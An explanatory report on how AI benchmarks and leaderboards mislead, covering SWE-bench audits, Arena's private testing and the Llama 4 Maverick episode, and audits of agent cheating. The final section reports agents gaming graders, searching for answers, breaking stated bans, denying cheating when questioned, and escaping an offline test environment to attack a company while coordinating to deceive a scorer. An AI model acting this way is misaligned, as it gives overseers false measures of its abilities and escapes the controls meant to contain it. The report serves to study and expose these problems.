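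The second advantage could have been larger, but its size depends on what the team changed after seeing each score, so it is unclear whether Baidu would have held the record if it had kept to the limit. The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other people's and asked it not to use the server or take part in the challenge for 12 months. The request also covered the challenge's other tasks, because these shared some of the same data.

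The team's leader, Ren Wu, signed an apology that described the episode as a mistake. Baidu later dismissed Wu, who told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and the cheating allegation was baseless.

### How SWE-bench Verified grades a fix

Coding benchmarks have since become as prominent as ImageNet was then, and SWE-bench is the best documented. Each task comes from an issue, usually a bug report or feature request, that developers have already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must change the code to resolve the issue.

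The grading software then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass if the model has resolved the issue. The other checks that the rest of the program still works. The model gets credit only if every test passes. Most of the risk arises because the project's developers wrote the tests to check their own fix, not every other reasonable fix.

OpenAI found many unfair tasks in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark released in 2023. It asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one. In August 2024 it released the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified, and most leading developers then reported their scores on the new version.

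On 23 February 2026, OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark it had helped to create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the issue didn't mention, and 5.1% had other faults.

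One task, for example, asks for a change that lets a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the task description, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. Another task describes only one of three faults that the original developers fixed together, but its tests check all three.

OpenAI chose tasks that its model found hard, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of the 138 tasks is 82, or 16% of all 500. If nobody could pass those 82 by solving the task as written, the highest score possible that way would be about 84%. Scores would then have risen more slowly near 80% even if models were still getting better at programming.

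### Why remembering the fix helps most on unfair tasks

The same audit found that the models' training data had included some of the answers. The projects are public, and many developers train their models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some of the original fixes. Claude quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini gave the new line of code for one task, and its position in the file, from the task's ID alone.

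Such memories help most when the tests demand something that the task leaves out, and help little on a fair task that the model could solve anyway. In one case, the tests required a setting called edit_only, which the issue did not mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it added the setting because it remembered it from a later version of the software. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is 6.2% of the benchmark. By comparison, the best score had risen 6.0 points over the previous six months.

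GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the missing details, and older models may have solved some of the same tasks, so this doesn't prove that memorization produced the rise. But it shows how a flaw that lowers scores can also favour models that were trained on the answers. Suppose 80 of 500 tasks are impossible to pass without knowing the original fix. Model A solves 95% of the other 420 tasks and has memorized no fixes, so it passes 399. Model B solves 90% of the 420, or 378, but has memorized the fixes to 30 of the impossible tasks, so it passes 408. B ranks first although A is better at programming. If the tests on those 80 tasks were fair, both models could solve most of them, and memorization would give B a much smaller advantage.

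It is unknown whether anything like this happened on the real leaderboard. OpenAI did not report how many fixes each model remembered or how many points this added to its score. OpenAI also competes with the other two developers, although it included its own model among the contaminated ones.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, looked for signs of contamination in the public results. They reasoned that if models had memorised the fixes, older tasks should be easier, because older code has had more time to spread. They found no clear relation between a task's age and how often the top ten entries solved it. But this is a weak test of memorisation, because every task dates from 2023 or earlier and recent models could have seen all of the fixes in training.

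Liu and colleagues also show why the leading scores are too close to tell apart. The top ten entries all solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so their order depended only on the other 164.

Each entry also combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. One Claude model's scores varied by almost 30 points across nine scaffolds, while 8.8 points separated first place from thirtieth. A model's rank on this leaderboard is therefore poor evidence of how much the model itself has memorized.

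### Tests that accept wrong fixes

OpenAI reviewed tasks that a model often failed, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct work. Tests that accept wrong work are more likely to be found in tasks that models pass, which Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined in *SWE-ABS*. They collected 11,041 passing patches, or proposed code changes, from the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified. They then had language models write additional tests, first to cover code that the existing tests missed and then to catch plausible but wrong fixes. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, about one in five.

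In one task, a program had to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test tried only passwords that were already text. Twenty-five patches, including one from the entry that led the leaderboard, passed the test even though they didn't convert other kinds of password.

| Entry | Original score (%) | Score with stronger tests (%) | Change in rank |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8 | 62.2 | 1st to 5th |
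| Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4 | 65.4 | 2nd to 1st |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8 | 61.2 | 3rd to 8th |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8 | 63.8 | 4th to 3rd |

The leader lost 83 tasks and the runner-up lost 60. The leader had been ahead by only seven, so on these figures it owed first place to wrong fixes that had passed the tests. This is the clearest sign in the SWE-bench record that a grading flaw affected rank as well as scores. However, the original top four all stayed in the top eight, and scores this close can easily change order by chance. Yu and colleagues also relied on language models to judge which fixes were correct. They tried to loosen tests that were too strict, but some of the new tests may still reject correct fixes.

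An earlier study, *UTBoost* (2025), found smaller effects. It added tests and corrected the software that reads the test results, which changed 11 of 45 rankings on SWE-bench Verified and 18 of 44 on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the original benchmark. According to Yu and colleagues, *UTBoost* strengthened only 10 of the 500 Verified tasks, while their own method strengthened about half.

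A model's careless mistake can pass a weak test that happens to miss it, even when the developer never aimed at such tests. The results therefore show that the leaderboard can reward wrong fixes, but they are not evidence that developers trained their models to produce them.

### From SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the evaluation organisation Epoch AI, now labels the older benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks had errors.

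SWE-Bench Pro, from Scale AI, has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. The tasks often require changes to several files. Scale AI also tried to make the tests fairer by adding written requirements to each task. OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, but less than in the older benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 random tasks. The most common fault was that the tests barely checked the required feature. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but every test supplied one. In another, the tests required a mistake that the project's developers later corrected, so a correct solution would fail.

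The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents examined these in detail, and a researcher who read their reports judged 200 of the tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

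Some tasks were too strict. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions one that asked for a single space where the hidden test expected two. According to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, less than five months after making it. This time it did not name a replacement.

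A score of 80.3% is hard to reconcile with the two audit figures unless models passed some tasks for the wrong reasons. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. The other broken tasks, about 25% of the benchmark, were too strict, too vague or misleading. If no model could pass those by solving the task as written, the highest possible score would be about 75%. Based on the researcher's judgements, it would be about 77%. The leading model must therefore have passed at least 20 to 40 tasks that reviewers considered unfair, unless the reviewers were too harsh. It could have guessed what the tests required, remembered the fix or found the fix during the run.

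Some agents did copy fixes from the projects' records. Jain found in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that blocking this lowered some models' scores far more than others'. Artificial Analysis had removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June because of such copying. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests.

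The change in order doesn't show which order was right, because the replacement test contained different tasks and Codex may have been better at those. Artificial Analysis dropped the replacement test in October, according to the version history in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

### What the repairs found

Scale AI released a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro in October 2026 with the AI company Reflection AI. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 engineers spent 404 hours on it. They accepted a change to a task's instructions only after a second engineer had solved the task from the new text alone. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Sorting these tasks by main fault shows whether their flaws would raise or lower scores.

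| Main fault | Tasks repaired or discarded | Effect on scores |
|---|---:|---|
| Grading software or test environment at fault | 247 | Lowers |
| Tests demand something the task doesn't state | 141 | Lowers |
| Task and tests contradict each other | 15 | Lowers |
| Tests too weak | 34 | Raises |
| Task gives away part of the solution | 22 | Raises |
| Other | 21 | Unclear |

The faults that can reject correct work outnumber those that make tasks too easy by 403 to 56. Leading systems now do extremely well on the 642 remaining tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4%, and every task has been passed by at least one leading system. These systems are newer than the ones that scored 80.3%, so the repairs can't explain the whole difference, but they clearly helped. In one task, the tests required a program to report an application as "Sample", while the instructions led models to write "Sample.app".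 Every system failed the task before the engineers corrected the instructions, and all five that tried it afterwards passed.

The count probably understates the faults that raise scores, because people look for the reason when a capable model fails a task but don't notice when a wrong fix passes. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that 23 of 100 sampled tasks in the repaired benchmark still accept a wrong fix. One such fix, which was supposed to rewrite database queries, was just a table of the 16 queries used in the tests. These results don't show that models on the leaderboard submit such fixes.

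The repairs also don't address memorization. Dan and colleagues note that the original fixes were public before the developers trained these models, and that blocking internet access during the test doesn't stop a model from using what it already knows. Both problems could affect which model ranks first, because Claude Opus 5 is only two tasks ahead of the next system, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Dan and colleagues advise against treating such small differences as differences in ability.

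## Leaderboards ranked by user votes or by a model acting as judge

A coding benchmark can test a program by running it. Many everyday requests, such as help with an awkward letter, have no answer key, so some leaderboards rank models by having people or another language model pick the better of two answers. A model can rise in these rankings by pleasing the judge, and it is harder to say which ways of doing that count as shortcuts.

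### How votes become a rating

The best-known leaderboard of this kind began in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and now goes by Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that is also used in sport. If R is a model's rating, the chance that A beats B is

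P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

If A is rated 1,400 and B 1,300, the exponent is −0.25, and A should win 1/(1 + 10^−0.25), or about 64%, of their contests. With a lead of 11 points, A should win only 51.6%. Arena's software picks the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable.

The formula also applies to models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A is 200 points above C and should beat it 76% of the time. This assumes that one number can describe each model. If A is better at programming and C at poetry, their ratings depend on what visitors ask, which changes over time. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the share of questions in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025.

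### Length, formatting and tone

People often ask questions they don't know the answer to, so they have trouble telling which of two answers is right, but they can easily see which is longer, better laid out or friendlier. In a 2023 experiment with deliberately flawed answers, Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

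LMArena introduced a correction called style control in August 2024. It adds the differences in style between two answers to the rating formula:

log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ(x_A − x_B).

Here β is a model's strength on a logarithmic scale, x measures an answer's length and its use of headings, bold type and lists, and γ is how strongly voters respond to those features. The software estimates β and γ together, and the corrected ranking uses only β. Length mattered far more than the other features. With the correction, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Models from different developers differ in how long their answers are and how much formatting they use, so style had affected the ranking as well as the scores.

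The correction can remove too much, because a longer answer may win by including something useful that the shorter one left out, and the formula would still count that as an effect of length. The correction can also remove too little, because it doesn't measure flattery or a chatty tone. The effects of style also vary by task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, they were different for web search, so Arena went back to uncorrected ratings on its search leaderboard in August 2025.

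In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if it came from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier replies. Neither effect is related to the quality of the answer, and Arena now corrects for both. The position effect shouldn't favour any developer, though, if Arena places the models at random.

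### Language models as judges

Human votes are slow to collect, so leaderboards such as AlpacaEval use a language model as the judge. It compares each model's answers with those of a fixed reference model, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins. In 2024 Yann Dubois and colleagues showed that the same GPT-4 model's score ranged from 23% to 64% depending on whether it was told to be concise or wordy. After they corrected for answer length, the range shrank to between 42% and 52%.

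The correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. This makes AlpacaEval more useful for predicting human votes without collecting them. The higher correlation is weaker evidence that the corrected scores measure quality, because Arena's voters also liked long answers.

Correcting for length doesn't protect a judge from deliberate manipulation. Later in 2024, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues tested a "null model" on AlpacaEval, which returns the same text whatever the question is. Its win rate after length correction was 86.5%, which would have put it in first place. The result isn't evidence that anyone had cheated this way, but it shows that a model can rank high with an automatic judge without any of the intended skill.

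### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Singh and colleagues gathered records of about two million Chatbot Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models being tested in secret, they also collected about 5,800 contests themselves in early 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of these models seldom appeared in contests.

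"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private models from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from university laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for images. The counts are approximate because they relied on the models' answers about who made them, which can be wrong. Some of Arena's own experimental systems, for example, named OpenAI or Google as their maker.

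Arena privately told developers how each variant had scored, and they could publish only the best. Singh and colleagues simulated this advantage by drawing variants' ratings at random around an average of 1,200. In the main text of their paper, they report that testing ten variants raised the best rating by about 100 points. In an appendix to the revised version, they report a gain of 50 points from 20 variants for the same simulation. The two figures are incompatible, since a spread that gives 50 points with 20 variants would give only about 41 with ten.

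They also ran two small experiments on the real leaderboard. In the first, they entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. In the second, they entered two versions of a larger model, both candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Private testing also gives developers data, because each contest sends a visitor's question to two models, and a developer that runs its own model can keep the questions it receives. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Old questions help to predict new ones, since about 7% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

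To test how much such data helps, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a small model on different mixtures of examples. They then had GPT-4o compare each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena.

| Share of training examples from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard (%) | Score on MMLU (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
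| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting to the arena. But practice at answering people's questions could make a model better at it in general without teaching it more college-level facts. Distinguishing overfitting from general improvement would require a test of open-ended questions from people who don't use Chatbot Arena.

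Their last complaint is about models that Arena stops showing. During seven weeks in spring 2025, 205 of the 243 public models appeared in an average of ten or fewer contests a day, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models, removing one while the mix of questions was changing altered the ranking. The simulation used invented win rates, so it doesn't show how much removing models affected the real leaderboard.

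### Arena's reply

Arena replied that the large simulated gain was unrelated to its leaderboard because the simulation used an arbitrary spread of ratings for the variants. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would fade as new votes came in.

The two sides roughly agree about identical variants and disagree mainly about variants that differ. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues' formula gives about 18 points. If the variants' true ratings instead have a standard deviation of 20 points, a figure Singh and colleagues use as an illustration, the highest-scoring of 27 variants with 3,000 votes each would score about 42 points above the average variant. About 4 of those points would be luck. The other 38 would reflect voters' real preference for that variant, so collecting new votes would not remove them.

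Singh and colleagues count all 42 points as bias. Arena would call the 38 an improvement, since it argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Arena's description fits if voters prefer the winning variant because it gives better answers. If they prefer it only because its answers are longer and friendlier, private testing has helped find the variant that best exploits voters' habits.

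Arena also pointed out that the ratings of the two identical copies had margins of error of about 20 to 27 points, so the gap between them was about one standard error. Chance alone would often produce a gap of that size. This supports Singh and colleagues' claim that a developer could benefit from publishing the luckier score, but it is weak evidence about leading models, which usually have many more votes than these copies did.

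Arena said that open models made up 40.9% of the total, not 8.8%, and that the paper's count had left out models such as Llama. In the revised paper, models with downloadable weights and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, so little of this disagreement remains. Arena also objected that the training experiment used ArenaHard, which is a fixed set of questions with an automatic judge. This is a fair point, and nobody has shown that the same training would raise a model's rating with human voters by as much.

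It is still disputed whether every developer had an equal chance to test in private. Arena said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that anyone could submit as many models as its systems could handle, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025. It also promised to state explicitly that all developers may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier policy was unclear on this.

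### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with the current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Developers get the results privately and may withdraw a variant |
| Limit private variants, for instance to three at a time | No fixed limit |
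| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such quota |
| Choose contests so as to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with exceptions |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena made other changes that address the same problems. Since July 2025 it has given more weight to contests involving models that appear less often. Since September 2025 it has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. New votes reduce the part of the score that was luck, but the developer still benefits from having chosen the variant voters liked best.

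In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025, so that outsiders could reproduce it. It now promises to publish only a fraction of the data. Outsiders still can't see how many variants a developer tried.

### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it said that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1,417 on LMArena, enough for second place. The downloadable version was different. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that testers soon noticed the model did much worse elsewhere than its rank suggested.

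LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which the model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then tested the released version, which came 32nd. Meta denied training on test sets and blamed its models' uneven quality on early problems at the services that hosted them.

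Style control moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth. Length and formatting, as LMArena measured them, therefore explain little of the 30-place gap between the two versions. The rest may have come from tone, which style control didn't cover, or from better answers. The gap may also exaggerate the difference in quality, since The Decoder notes that many models' ratings were very close.

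The released version's arena rank agrees reasonably well with other measures. It placed 32nd among roughly 240 models, in the top 13%. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* reports that it ranked 15th of 101 models at its release, in the top 15%, on an index that combines many benchmarks. This comparison is rough because the two lists contain different models, and one model can't show how well votes track other measures in general. But the agreement suggests that the version built for the arena was the exception.

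This is the clearest case in which a developer made a special version of a model for a leaderboard and gained a high rank with it. It is weaker evidence that the leaderboard changed the models people use, because Meta released a different version. When Arena lists a model shortly before its public release, the developer must now confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ.

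### Researchers who use rankings they distrust

Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight computer scientists, all of whom doubted that leaderboards were reliable. One brought up the Llama 4 episode. They still used rankings as a rough guide to which models were worth trying, and one described a ranking as a prior that narrows the search. Most then ran their own trials, and some waited weeks or months before trying a newly top-ranked model.

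All eight preferred leaderboards based on votes to those based on fixed tests. They thought real users' questions were closer to their own needs, and some found benchmark scores hard to interpret. Seven mentioned that companies can tune their models to fixed benchmarks, and five that people can manipulate votes. Four wanted to know who the voters were.

The unanimous preference is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the eight were new to leaderboards and the interviewer had shown them examples of both kinds, so some were giving a first impression. The interviews do suggest how a misleading rank could still do harm among people who distrust it. Even if they carefully test the models they try, they may never try one that is too far down the list.

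### A shortcut or something users value

Whether a pleasant style is a shortcut depends on what a vote is supposed to measure. If it is supposed to measure which answer people prefer on first reading, then style is part of the skill, and the experimental Maverick deserved its rank. But Arena's stated aim is broader: to evaluate models in ways "grounded in real-world uses". An answer that people like at first can still be wrong or useless.

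Users' first impressions of a model can differ from its lasting value. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Small-scale tests before the release had suggested that users liked it. OpenAI said afterwards that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. The update was not a leaderboard entry, but leaderboard votes cast seconds after reading an answer are also short-term feedback.

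Since June 2026 Arena has also ranked AI agents by what happens during real work, such as whether users download the resulting files, complain or ask the agent to try again. These signals reflect usefulness more closely than votes do, but they can also be flawed. One score originally counted only whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user had corrected it, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to do well, and one that made none earned no credit. Arena changed the formula in September.

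Voters often have good reason to value clear layout and a friendly tone, so not every gain from style is a shortcut. The case for calling a gain a shortcut is strongest when style makes people prefer an answer with mistakes, as in Wu and Aji's experiment. Arena's votes probably select for both usefulness and immediate appeal. Style control can't separate the two, because it removes the effect of length whether or not the extra words were useful. A better test would show people the same content in different styles, or ask them again after they had checked the answer and tried to use it.

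## Audits of AI agents that pass without doing the task

Meta built a special version of Llama 4 Maverick for Arena's voters, but an AI agent can exploit a test without anyone building it to do so. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, letting it type commands, read files and often search the web until it finishes a task. A model that only answers questions can use only the shortcuts it learned in training, whereas an agent can discover the answer or a grading flaw during the test, and its developer may not know.

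*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that near-perfect scores were possible on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a single task. Agents have also cheated in real evaluations. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from an environment that should have been offline and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 of the agents exchanged messages about how to deceive the automatic scorer.

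The US standards institute, NIST, distinguishes between agents that obtain the solution improperly and agents that exploit a gap in the scoring. It counts both as cheating, even if the agent broke no explicit rule. A leaderboard score obtained in either way overstates the agent's skill, whether or not the agent broke a rule.

### Training that rewards a pass

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, software grades the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful ones. If the grader accepts a shortcut, training reinforces it just as it would a skill.

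Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural opportunities to cheat, such as skipping a required check. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained heavily with reinforcement learning. R1-Zero cheated far more often than the related DeepSeek-V3 on the same tasks. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning encourages cheating, but it comes from only one pair of models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's score suggests that a developer can train a capable agent without this side effect.

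Agents also respond to what they are told about the grading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested agents based on six leading models and told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, 33% cheated. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

Competition could encourage cheating indirectly. A developer who wants a higher coding score can train on more automatically graded tasks, and the model may learn to exploit weak graders. A model can do this even if it understands what people want. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code but disavowed such strategies when asked about them.

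### An audit of 22 models

Few audits cover enough models to show whether cheating changes their ranking. *Every Model Cheats*, by Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the AI security company Dreadnode, covers enough. It used 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking-contest puzzles in which the agent must find a weakness in a program or cipher to obtain a secret piece of text. People have published solutions to these puzzles, and the agents could search the web.

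Each of the 22 models tried each task once under each of three conditions. The baseline instructions didn't mention cheating. The standard instructions asked the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately and not look for the answer. The severe instructions listed the banned actions and warned that the evaluators were watching and would fail any agent that cheated.

A language model read the records of all 1,518 runs, and a program searched them for suspicious actions. The language model then reconsidered the cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled any that were still in doubt. Looking for the solution to the particular puzzle counted as cheating, but reading about a general technique did not.

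In the baseline condition, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating. Excluding these lowered the average success rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks, but only two without cheating. The only model that never cheated passed no tasks.

### Whether the ranking changes

Ranking the models in Kouremetis and colleagues' results by all passes gives a similar order to ranking them by clean passes, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Of the 219 pairs of models with different numbers of passes, 13 change order. The table shows the top five models and four others whose positions changed.

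| Model | All passes, baseline (rank) | Clean passes, baseline (rank) | Clean passes, standard instruction | Clean passes, severe instruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 (1st) | 15 (joint 1st) | 12 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 (joint 2nd) | 15 (joint 1st) | 17 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 (joint 2nd) | 11 (3rd) | 14 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 (joint 2nd) | 8 (8th) | 20 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 (5th) | 10 (4th) | 9 | 11 |
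| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 (joint 9th) | 9 (joint 5th) | 12 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 (joint 9th) | 2 (joint 15th) | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 (joint 11th) | 7 (joint 9th) | 3 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 (joint 11th) | 3 (14th) | 10 | 10 |

Some of the falls are large, but the evidence that any pair was originally in the wrong order is weak. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks by chance. Only one of the 13 reversed pairs has a gap of more than four clean passes. In that pair, Gemini 3 Flash overtakes GPT-5.4 by seven clean passes to two. With the standard instruction, GPT-5.4 was ahead again, by nine to three.

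The top models relied on cheating about as much as the others. Cheating was involved in 36% of passes by the four highest-scoring models and 38% of passes by the other models. Models with more clean passes also tended to have slightly more cheated ones (correlation 0.31). A leaderboard based on these results would have had inflated scores, but it would not have favoured weak models that cheated over strong ones that didn't.

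*Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes a similar problem on a security leaderboard run by the software company Endor Labs. New models and coding agents, especially Claude Opus 4.8, had scored well, but a closer review found that cheating had inflated some of the scores.

### What instructions not to cheat achieved

Cheated passes in the Dreadnode audit fell from 78 in the baseline condition to 30 with the standard instruction and 11 with the severe one. The 30 excludes Grok 4.20, which mostly stopped without attempting the tasks.

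The total number of passes changed much less. With the standard instruction, the other 21 models' cheated passes fell from 75 to 30, but their honest passes rose by almost as many, so their total only fell from 205 in the baseline to 204. With the severe instruction, all 22 models together passed 185 tasks, down from 210. Chance could account for a difference of about 19, so some of this drop is probably real.

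The agents could evidently have solved many of the puzzles they cheated on. Claude Opus 4.8 had eight clean passes in the baseline condition and 20, more than any other model, when asked to solve the puzzles legitimately. The average rate of clean passes rose from 26.1% to 36.0% with the standard instruction and to 34.4% with the severe one. If those figures are closer to the models' real skill, cheating inflated the average score by about 6 or 7 points rather than 15.

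For the same reason, subtracting the cheated passes doesn't necessarily make a ranking more accurate. The ranking by clean passes under the severe instruction has a correlation of 0.91 with the baseline ranking by all passes and 0.86 with the baseline ranking by clean passes. The difference is small, but there is no sign that removing cheated passes gave a better measure of what the models could do without cheating.

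These results also suggest that cheating gave agents little competitive advantage on this test, since agents told to work honestly passed about as many tasks. The advantage could be much larger on tasks the models can't solve, where cheating is the only way to pass.

Even with the severe instruction, eight models had at least one cheated pass. Cases of looking for solutions online fell from 161 to 25, but cases of looking for the answer in the test environment rose from 15 to 20. In seven runs, the agent mentioned the ban in its reasoning and then broke it.

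Instructions may also reduce cheating on one test but not on another. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by MIRI, a research institute that warns of extreme risks from AI, includes a test in which agents cheated in 80% of runs with the original instructions. They cheated in 95% when asked to use only the methods the task's designer probably intended.

### Why earlier audits found much less cheating

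In 2025 NIST found successful cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench runs and 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified runs, and described both figures as lower bounds. In 2026 Adam Stein, Davis Brown and colleagues found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%. That is more than ten times NIST's Cybench rate, partly because it counts only successful runs.

NIST's figure is a share of all runs, while Dreadnode's 37.1% is a share of passes. Cheated passes made up 15.4% of all Dreadnode's baseline runs, still about 50 times NIST's rate. Kouremetis and colleagues point out that, unlike earlier audits, they counted failed attempts to cheat. That helps explain their finding that agents tried to cheat on 33% of tasks, but it doesn't affect the share of passes.

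Dreadnode's definition of cheating matters more, because it included any search that named the puzzle or its contest, even if the agent found nothing useful. Some of the 78 cheated passes may therefore have been honest solutions that followed a fruitless search. Dreadnode also gave its agents a web search tool and, in the baseline condition, no reason to avoid it. Other evaluators' default instructions may have discouraged cheating.

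The audits also tested different models. NIST identified three cases for GPT-5, one for OpenAI's o3 and none for nine other models, most of them older or smaller. All the models in the Dreadnode audit were newer than o3, and all but one were newer than GPT-5, so they may have been better at finding solutions.

The rate can also vary widely between tests. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on its general set of tasks and in more than 30% on a set of research engineering tasks. The 37.1% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on agent benchmarks in general.

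Other evaluators agree that the behaviour is widespread. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. In METR's experience a year earlier, by contrast, models readily disavowed cheating.

### Tasks that no agent can pass honestly

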